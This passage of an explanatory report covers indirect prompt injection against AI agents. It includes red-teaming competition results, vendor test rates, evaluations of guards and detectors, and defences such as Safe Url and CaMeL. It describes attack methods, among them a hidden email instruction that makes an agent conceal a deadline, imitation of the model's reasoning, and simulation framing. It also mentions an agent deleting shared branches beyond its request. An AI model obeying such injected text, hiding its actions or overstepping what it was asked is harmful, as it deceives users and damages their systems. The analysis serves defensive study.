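Gray Swan held another competition in late 2025, this time only for indirect injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, working with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, several model developers and CAISI, the AI standards centre within NIST. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

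To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. Text in a marketing email tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply revealed it.

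Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The similarity to the earlier competition's 3.4% is a coincidence, since the earlier contestants could also attack directly, did not have to hide anything, and faced older models.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, attackers succeeded roughly 60 times in about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and those successes covered 13 of the 37 behaviours in the main rounds. Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro covered all 37. For every model, successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

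Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents within a single turn. Attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a customer who writes to the example company knows neither. However, the requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its reply concealed only about half of those attacks. A thief who wants a refund may not care whether the assistant mentions it afterwards, in which case 8.5% would be too low for a thief with the same knowledge of the conversation.

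Attacks also succeeded more often against agents using tools (4.8%) than against those operating a computer (3.1%) or writing code (2.5%). The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios, drawn from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. Of the 27 attack strategies they identified, imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded most often (4.3%). This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer the role of a text largely from its style, although most of the models attacked here had their reasoning mode switched off.

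### Do attacks carry over to other models?

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 competition models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. An attack's success depended heavily on which model it had worked on in the competition. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on every other competition model, at rates between 44% and 81%. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

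CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same asymmetry. If the example company used a robust model for its assistant and a cheaper, weaker one for the billing agent, an injection that got past the assistant would probably work on the billing agent too.

Some attacks needed almost no adaptation. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the conversation as a simulation the attacker controlled. Between them, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A small group of skilled people therefore had a large influence on the results, and probably would outside a competition as well.

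Buying a more capable model is not a reliable defence. The researchers compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack (correlation −0.31), but with only 13 models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Even if the correlation is real, it would explain only about a tenth of the variation in attack success. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. The researchers think that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, and the 2025 competition's results also suggested this.

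Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, mentions rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for indirect injections against production agent harnesses. The bounty should resemble a real company's situation more closely than tests of a model with simulated tools do.

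### Rates for current models

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test on 1,810 attacks from the Gray Swan competitions of early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, averaged across behaviours. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

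Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate in the 2025 competition was also 8.5%, but that was per attempt and included attacks people were still developing. Astra's 8.5% was over 15 attempts, which would be about 0.6% per attempt if each had the same independent chance of working. The two models still aren't comparable, because attackers used different texts and only Astra's test specified that safeguards were on.

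OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach in adversarial training, so part of this large improvement may come from training on similar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

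Another test gave a browsing agent access to a simulated message board containing instructions to, for example, reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour. Sol's failure rate is therefore 3.8%, 27% or 52%, depending on the test, and none of these is its true rate.

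Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its latest Opus model, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions, so these results do not show that it is safe from injection.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a Gray Swan test of more general injections, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2.0% can be ranked against Astra's 8.5% only if both tests used the same attacks, harness and safeguards. Both results come from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts, but that doesn't establish that the other conditions matched.

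Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as about 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets (a common rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials to get a 95% upper limit). Test scenarios are not a random sample, and attackers will look for pages the testers did not think of.

For two older Claude models, the attack success rate depended strongly on the setting and safeguards. VentureBeat, a technology news site, took the Opus 4.6 figures from a system card published in February 2026.

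| Model and setting | Attempts counted | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 200 | 0% | — |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | — |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

Opus 4.6 ran with extended thinking in the graphical interface. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat says the attacks came from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts to its target. Because the tests differed, the worse results in the coding rows don't necessarily mean that Anthropic's models became worse.

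The graphical interface rows also show the limits of the formula for repeated attempts. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts 95% after 15 attempts and near certainty after 200, but the reported rate after 200 was 78.6%, probably because some targets were easy to attack and others resisted every attempt. Astra's 8.5% is also an average, so it could mean that every scenario carries a small risk or that a few scenarios fail almost every time. The example company would need to know which is true, because handling tickets might be one of those few.

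These rates cannot be used as estimates for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, or for Google's Gemini 4, because robustness can change sharply between versions. On the replayed attacks from the late-2025 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16%. A general promise of safeguards also doesn't imply protection against prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology to prevent misuse. These address harmful use of the model by its user, not attacks on the user through content such as a stranger's email.

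Google describes prompt injection as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

### From test rates to real attacks

A success rate is only one part of the risk. For attacks that arrive in the ordinary flow of messages, a rough estimate is

successful attacks per year = messages per year × share carrying a serious injection × success rate per attempt.

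Suppose the example company's assistant reads 1,000 outside messages a day, and one in 10,000 carries a competent injection. That makes about 37 attempts a year. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, the company could expect one success every five or six years; at 8.5%, it could expect about three a year. The success rates come from a competition that favoured attackers, and the share of hostile messages is invented. Competitions and system cards don't measure that share, so estimating it requires evidence of what attackers are doing.

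Google looked for evidence of prompt injection attacks on the public web in a survey it published in April 2026. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They searched for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote examples of it.

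Much of what remained was not criminal either. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone. Others were meant to make AI summaries include useful context or recommend a business over its competitors. Many site owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files on the user's machine, but most looked like experiments by individual website owners. Few used the advanced methods that security researchers had published.

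The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

The survey probably understates how sophisticated attackers are, because a search for familiar phrases finds crude injections but misses those that resemble ordinary business correspondence, which OpenAI considers the most effective kind. The archive also leaves out most social media and cannot include private email or support tickets. The example company receives most of its outside text through email and support tickets, so for that company the survey is only weak evidence that serious attacks are rare.

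Other security companies report similar activity. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a study by the security firm Forcepoint from the same week as Google's. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, also concerns web-based injections found outside the laboratory. Finding an injection on a web page is evidence that somebody wrote it, but doesn't establish that any agent read or obeyed it.

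Researchers carried out the best-documented successful attacks on real products, including EchoLeak, the WhatsApp demonstration and the July 2026 attacks that Constantin reported. These cases prove that products in everyday use had exploitable flaws, but they don't measure how often criminals exploit such flaws, and counting them as crimes would exaggerate the threat. But a published demonstration gives criminals a method to copy, so a flaw with no known victims when researchers disclose it may still be exploited in the following year.

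### Why does OWASP rank injection first?

OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first in its list of the ten greatest risks to language-model applications, published in August and separate from its list for agents. Practitioners had also ranked it first in the two previous years. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had been based only on recorded incidents.

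To compile its list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and records of harm caused by AI, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Cyber Security News, it gave about 75% of the weight to practitioners' votes and 25% to the incident data. If each risk were scored from 0 to 1 on votes and again on incidents, a risk with full marks from voters and no incidents would score 0.75 overall. A risk with full marks for incidents would need more than two-thirds of the available marks from voters to overtake it. Injection's top position therefore reflects what practitioners fear most and is not evidence that injection is the most common cause of harm.

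The practitioners may still be right. OWASP explains the low count by saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Recent system cards lend this some support, since models and safeguards have improved a great deal. But the explanation fits earlier years less well. In spring 2025, contestants broke every agent they attacked, and the EchoLeak email got past every control it met. If criminals had been trying hard at the time, defences that weak should have let through a visible wave of incidents. OWASP would need figures for blocked attacks to test its explanation properly, and companies seldom publish these from their logs.

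Another possibility is that serious attacks have been rare. Google's survey is consistent with this, and so is its observation that criminals consider whether an attack is worth the effort. Until recently, an agent that followed a malicious instruction often failed to carry it out properly, and it was easier to steal a password with an ordinary phishing email. Rarity explains the low count in 2025 better than mitigation does. It is also the least reassuring explanation, because attackers can choose to attempt more of these attacks.

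Under-reporting is harder to test because it would show up as an absence of evidence, but there are good reasons to expect some. The late-2025 competition produced thousands of attacks that left no obvious sign in the agent's reply, and logs can look normal when an agent acts under its own trusted identity. Incidents may also be misclassified. If an injection causes the example company's assistant to leak a customer's details, someone may record it as a disclosure of sensitive information, which is second on OWASP's list and well represented in the data. Another 1,075 incidents had too little detail to classify.

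Under-reporting probably doesn't fully explain the low incident count, though. Stolen data may go unnoticed for years, but an unexplained refund shows up in the accounts and a deleted database stops a service. If criminals were regularly using injection to cause losses of that kind, more victims would probably have traced the cause by now. Most plausibly, serious attacks were rare until at least early 2026, some went unrecorded, and better defences have only recently begun to help. The example company cannot reliably quantify its risk from this evidence, and a low incident count is no reason to give the assistant more access. OWASP advises assuming that injected text will eventually get past the model's defences, and limiting in advance what the model may do and where its output may go.

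## What can checks on a model's input and output catch?

Companies that follow OWASP's advice still want to stop as many injections as they can. They usually use guards, which inspect text and tool calls entering and leaving the model. A guard that finds a problem can block the item, attach a warning or end the run. Guards are easy to add because they need no change to the model. How much they catch depends on how they detect problems and which traffic the developer has them inspect.

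### Rules, classifiers and judges

A fixed rule compares an item with a pattern or a list. For example, the built-in checks in OpenAI's free Guardrails library include a URL filter with allowed and blocked sites. A rule gives the same result every time and takes almost no time to run, but it covers only what its author thought of. One sample rule in OpenAI's documentation rejects any tool call that contains "sk-", the opening characters of an OpenAI secret key, but it doesn't catch secrets in other formats.

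A trained classifier is a small model that scores a piece of text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers built to detect prompt injection, with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Models of that size are small enough to run on every tool result.

A judge is a general-purpose model prompted to decide whether something looks wrong. It can take the user's request into account, which most classifiers can't, but it is slower. The judge described in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* runs before and after each tool call and typically takes about 1.5 seconds per check with its default model, GPT-4.1 mini. An agent that made 100 tool calls in sequence would wait about five minutes for these checks.

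### Where a guard can sit

A guard can run at four points in the agent loop, and each point leaves it without something it would need.

| Point | What the guard inspects | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The request, before the agent starts | Everything the agent reads afterwards |
| Tool result | Outside text, before it enters the context | Facts that would show whether the text is true |
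| Proposed tool call | The action and its details | Often, the reason for the action |
| Final answer | The text about to reach the user | A way to undo actions already taken |

In the running example, an employee asks the assistant to deal with a ticket. A guard on the user's input checks only that harmless request, because the ticket arrives later as a tool result. A guard on the final answer may also miss an attack, because the assistant emails the customer through a tool call and its final answer is only a report to the employee.

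The remaining two points are more useful against indirect injection. In OpenAI's example of its judge, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo. If the model proposes a wire transfer as well as a weather lookup, the judge flags the transfer as unrelated to the request. But it doesn't flag related actions that help with the user's goal, and a refund is closely related to a ticket about a double charge. The judge could therefore stop the assistant from altering code on a ticket's instructions, yet let through a refund that the customer isn't owed.

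Developers also have to decide what to withhold from a judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two guards in the company's coding agent, which otherwise asks the user to approve each risky step. One scans tool results for injections and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds something suspicious. The other is a judge that inspects proposed actions, except low-risk ones such as reading files or editing them within the project. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results because hostile text in them could mislead the judge as well as the agent. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations because a mistaken agent could persuade the judge to allow a bad action.

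One drawback is that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job number, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic also tried giving the judge everything, but that made it worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

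A judge of this type can catch harm that involves no attacker. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it deleted branches on the shared server. As with the gym bookings, there were no injected instructions to find, but a guard could compare the deletion with the user's request.

The judge runs in two stages. Anthropic found that the first, a quick yes-or-no pass, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by its staff. A slower pass with reasoning then reviewed the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented.

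According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later version of the guard blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands in a controlled study, where human approvers caught 13.6%. The two versions' miss rates, 17% and 11%, come from different sets of actions, so they don't measure how much the guard improved.

### Coverage in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, offers guards for user input, final output and tools. The rules on when each guard runs are easy to get wrong. The table combines two OpenAI documents, *Guardrails and human review* and the more detailed *Guardrails*, which covers the JavaScript version of the toolkit.

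| Guard | When it runs | When it doesn't run |
|---|---|---|
| Input | On the user's initial input, for the first agent in the chain | For any later agent |
| Output | On the final answer, for the agent that produces it | For any earlier agent |
| Tool | Before and after each call to a custom tool that carries the guard | For tools OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for shell commands, computer control and file patches |

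An unofficial copy of the Python version's documentation, also titled *Guardrails*, lists web search, file search and hosted MCP connections among the tools that these guards don't cover. The guards also don't cover the call that hands a task to another agent.

Suppose the example company built its two agents with this toolkit, and the assistant hands a ticket to the billing agent, which hands it back when it has finished. The assistant is then both the first agent and the last, so input and output guards attached to the billing agent would never run, and a developer who saw them in the code might not realise this. The refund tool therefore needs its own guard. OpenAI recommends placing the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. A tool guard can also inspect the text of tickets that the assistant reads through a custom tool, but it never receives tickets read through a hosted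 MCP connection.

Codex has an automatic reviewer for risky actions, but OpenAI warns that applications built with the Agents SDK do not inherit it.

By default, an input guard runs in parallel with the agent so the user doesn't have to wait. If the guard finds a problem, it stops the run, but the agent may already have called tools. A judge that takes 1.5 seconds can easily finish after a fast tool has sent an email. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the guard has finished, so a rejected request causes no tool calls. OpenAI advises blocking mode where the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high. For an assistant that can send mail and change code, the delay is probably worth accepting. Output guards don't have this setting because they always run after the agent has finished.

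### When the check itself fails

A guard can crash or lose its connection to the model it relies on. The developer has to decide in advance whether the system will then carry on without the check (fail open) or stop (fail closed).

OpenAI's Guardrails library, which is separate from the Agents SDK but works with it, fails open by default. OpenAI's *Quickstart* explains that if a check can't run, for example because the model name is invalid, the library reports that the check found no violation and the application continues. A stricter setting raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the stricter setting "fail-secure", but a reader could take "fail-safe" to mean that the system blocks when a check can't run.

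This default applies only to checks that fail to run. When a check runs and detects a violation, the library blocks execution, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. If the violation is in a tool call, the library rejects that call and lets the agent continue, unless the developer has chosen to halt the whole run.

With the default settings, a typing error in the configuration could leave the example company with a guard that never inspects anything, and staff would see no alarms, just as if there had been no attacks. If the guard instead failed closed, blocking whatever it couldn't check, an outage at its model provider would stop customer support. OpenAI recommends stricter handling as the stakes rise. For agents that carry out authorised security testing, it tells developers to fail closed if a reviewer times out or is unavailable. The company could reasonably do the same for refunds and code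 changes, and let internal searches continue unchecked.

A blocked message can still reach the model on the next turn. Chat applications send the whole conversation to the model at every turn, including any blocked message that the application added to the history before the guard approved it. OpenAI therefore advises adding user messages to the history only after the checks pass.

### Twenty injections among 100,000 items

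Even a guard that runs every time can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a large organisation's agents read 100,000 items a day, 20 of which contain injections, and a guard catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Each day, the guard catches 19 injections, misses one and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 54 is real.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

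where p is the share of items that carry an injection, r is the share of injections caught and f is the share of harmless items flagged. Because p is tiny here, f matters far more than r. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add one true alarm a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the guard could flag only about one harmless item in 5,000.

Published benchmarks can hide this. OpenAI tested its judge on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained misbehaviour. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless conversations, the default model caught 98.6% of those with misbehaviour, so about 99% of the alarms in that test would be real. With the same two rates and 20 injections in 100,000 items, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

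Whether 1,000 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If a person spent two minutes on each, they would take about 34 hours of work a day. If the guard dropped every flagged item, agents would fail at many ordinary tasks, and more than 1% of tasks would be affected because most involve several items. Warning the agent is much less disruptive. In Claude Code, the agent is told why an action was blocked and can try another approach. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

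A small company would have fewer false alarms to review. The example company receives 1,000 outside messages a day. With one serious injection per 10,000 messages, as before, the same guard would raise about ten false alarms a day, and a real injection would arrive about once every ten days. Somebody could review ten alarms a day, but might stop reading them closely after a week of harmless ones.

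### Catch rates on real tool results

Liu's results suggest that few detectors would match the guard in this example on an agent's own traffic. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and Slack) and τ-bench (customer service for a retailer and an airline). No attacker or model was involved, so every result was certain to be harmless. At their default settings, the fifteen detectors wrongly flagged between none and over 90% of these results, depending on the detector.

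One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results, and since most tasks involve several results, that would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. A low false alarm rate on ordinary prose did not guarantee a low rate on structured data. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of harmless business emails but 66.9% of the customer service results, which arrive as structured database records.

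Liu then planted published attacks in the results and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless items. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides injections in emails, tables and coding answers. That is almost exactly the rate in the worked example. On AgentDojo, it caught 2.1%. At that rate, the guard in the example would catch one injection every two or three days and still raise 1,000 false alarms a day.

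The difference seems to come from training. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, but not the BIPIA attacks that Liu used for testing. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help PIGuard catch it when the surrounding text was different.

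The strongest guard in the study, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Its developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, none of which came from the benchmarks. At its default setting, it raised no false alarms on the 339 harmless AgentDojo results. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, or nearly 900 false alarms a day in the worked example.

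Apart from PIGuard on its home benchmark, no detector caught more than 39% of injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. Liu advises measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool results before buying a detector, and finding out what the supplier trained it on. The example company could measure false alarms with a week of its logs.

### When legitimate work looks like an attack

To avoid judging text by its appearance, some newer guards estimate what caused the agent to propose an action. They treat the action as suspect if outside text influenced it more than the user did. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confuses what influenced an action with who authorised it. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look the number up with a tool. The tool's output then strongly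 influences the transfer, even though the user chose the recipient.

To isolate the effect, the researchers built 24 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same user permission and final action, and differed only in whether one necessary detail, such as an account number, came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored the cases with a method based on *CausalArmor* (2026), which removes each source from the context in turn and measures how much support the action loses. They reconstructed the method from its published description because the code was unavailable.

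In all 24 pairs, the action looked more like an attack to the guard when the detail came from the tool. Sending the money to someone else looked worse still on average, so the score did contain information about threats. But the harmless change of source moved the score further than the change from an authorised action to an unauthorised one, so no threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. With the threshold set to avoid every false alarm, the guard caught 25% of unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with another.

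The researchers also tested AgentWatcher, a judge that applies written rules to the most influential text. On 200 attacked tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 60% to 28%. In a separate test, where the outside text conflicted with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged all 24 authorised actions along with all 24 unauthorised ones.

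A third guard, AttriGuard, checks whether the agent would still propose a tool call if outside text had less control over it. In tests on 14 complete tasks containing text that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised result occurred in 24.3% of runs without the guard and 2.9% with it. After AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 cases. It also blocked nine legitimate proposals, and the agent recovered from none of those.

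The 24 pairs are artificial, so they can't show how often the problem arises in practice, but it should arise often at the example company. An employee who asks the assistant to resolve a double charge rarely types the invoice number or the amount, so almost every legitimate refund depends on details from tools. *CausalArmor* recommends using its method as one layer among several and rechecking its accuracy periodically.

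### Are input filters worth having?

OpenAI is sceptical of what it calls AI firewalling, in which a classifier between the agent and the outside world sorts malicious input from the rest. In its experience, such systems don't usually catch fully developed social engineering. To recognise the email about a company restructuring as an attack, a filter would need information on whether last Thursday's meeting took place and whether the compliance system at the given address belonged to the company, which better training on the wording of attacks doesn't provide.

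*When the Manual Lies* (2026) found a similar weakness with poisoned tool descriptions, which presented a harmful step as necessary for the tool to work. Filters based on Meta's Llama Guard model reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o by only 15.3%, and the rate rose on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filters failed for the reason OpenAI gives, which is that the request looked like normal operation. Meta designed Llama Guard to recognise harmful content in general, so a specialised detector might do better.

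The case for filters rests on two other points. First, many attacks take little effort. Google's survey of the public web found mostly crude injections that used familiar phrases, and Liu's best detectors caught most attacks of that sort with few false alarms. A filter that stops them forces attackers to put effort into each target. Second, filters produce evidence of attacks. If a guard has an independent 95% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker can expect about 19 blocked attempts before one succeeds. Those 19 alarms would be lost among 1,000 false ones a day, but if they all came from one customer's account, they would stand out once somebody grouped the alarms by sender.

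Willison has written that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will search for the remaining 1%. Twenty independent attempts against the guard that catches 95% of attacks have a 64% chance of at least one success. Alarms from the blocked attempts are worth having if the worst outcome is one small refund, but they may come too late if a single success would expose every mailbox. A filter is therefore useful for reducing the number of attacks and noticing them, but it can't justify giving the agent more access.

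Tests also tend to overstate how well guards work. As Liu notes, adaptive attacks have broken many published defences that did well against fixed lists of attacks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test auto mode, made 720 attempts against each of several Claude models in July 2026, and none succeeded. However, the attacks were designed for an older model, and only 0.09% on average succeeded against the newer models without the guard, so there were almost no otherwise successful attacks for the guard to block.

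In the same evaluation, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. If the review accounts for the difference, it cut the success rate by more than two thirds. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher later got past auto mode with an attack in which each step looked reasonable by itself.

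### Safe Url, a check at the sink

OpenAI's Safe Url covers one sink, the web addresses that ChatGPT opens, and does not detect malicious text. Those addresses can carry data out, as the image address did in EchoLeak.

The obvious remedy is a list of trusted sites, but OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why it falls short. Many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts at a trusted address can end at an attacker's. A strict list would also cause so many warnings that users would learn to click through them. Safe Url instead checks whether the exact address was already public:

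1. OpenAI runs a crawler that records addresses on the open web, with no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in that record.
3. If it finds one, the page or image loads.
4. If it doesn't, the software either tells the agent to try another way or warns the user and asks for a decision.

An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain secrets from it. An image address that a model composed from someone's private mail would almost certainly be new, so it would not load silently. This holds however persuasive the injection was, because the check never reads the injected text.

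The check also raises false alarms. In OpenAI's example, a link to a car search reveals that the user lives in London, which may be what the user wants. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so every link to them needs confirmation.

Safe Url's guarantee is also narrow. It is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a URL, but it doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy or prevent an injection from distorting an answer. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a researcher who reported the original flaw in 2023, calls the current version a significant improvement but not a complete fix, since small amounts of information can still leak. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023 but left it out of its macOS and iOS apps, so the researcher sees incomplete adoption as a continuing risk. The guards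 in the Agents SDK that never run pose a similar problem.

In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, a stricter option that limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison welcomes it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. For the example company, checks on web addresses would block the route that EchoLeak used, but would not stop the assistant from including one customer's details in a reply to another.

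## Can an agent be built so that injected text cannot choose its actions?

A guard has to recognise a bad instruction or action. Other defences depend less on recognition because the agent decides what to do before it reads any outside text, so an instruction hidden in a ticket comes too late to add an action. These designs suit tasks that a model can plan in advance, and researchers have proved theorems about some of them. But outside text can still corrupt the information that the planned actions use, and the protection makes the agent considerably less useful.

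### Two models with different powers

The simplest version comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If an employee asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

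1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the employee reads the summary.

The privileged model handles only the names VAR1 and VAR2. An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox might mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything. Willison makes one exception, which lets the privileged model see an answer from a fixed list, such as "billing" or "fault", once the controller has checked that it is on the list.

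Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", because it makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The proposal also assumes that the user's own words are safe, so if an employee pastes a customer's message into a request, that text reaches the privileged model too.

Another weakness, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025, is that the planned actions often need a value that only the quarantined model can supply, such as an address or a document name. If an injection changes the address, the agent still makes the calls it planned but sends the document to the wrong person.

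### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design, which keeps the two models and adds three things.

The first addition is a written plan, which the privileged model produces by turning the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second is a custom interpreter, which runs the program, makes the tool calls and attaches a label to every value. Each label records where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from an outsider's email is also marked as coming from an outsider. The third is a set of policies. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and their labels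 to a small function that returns "allow" or "deny".

Following labelled data through a program in this way is called information-flow control, which computer scientists were studying in the 1970s. CaMeL's labels are called capabilities, but unlike Hardy's, they describe a piece of data without granting anyone the right to use it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee of the example company has a customer's email open and tells the assistant, "Send the report to the address in this email." The planner knows only that sentence. It writes a program along these lines:

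```
email   = read_open_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model(
              "Find the address for the report", email,
              answer_type=EmailAddress)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter runs it line by line. The table lists what text in the email could affect.

| Part of the task | Where it came from | Can text in the email change it? |
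|---|---|---|
| Which tools run, and in what order | The employee's request, through the planner | No |
| The file attached | The company's files | No |
| The address | The email, through the quarantined model | Yes, to any other email address |

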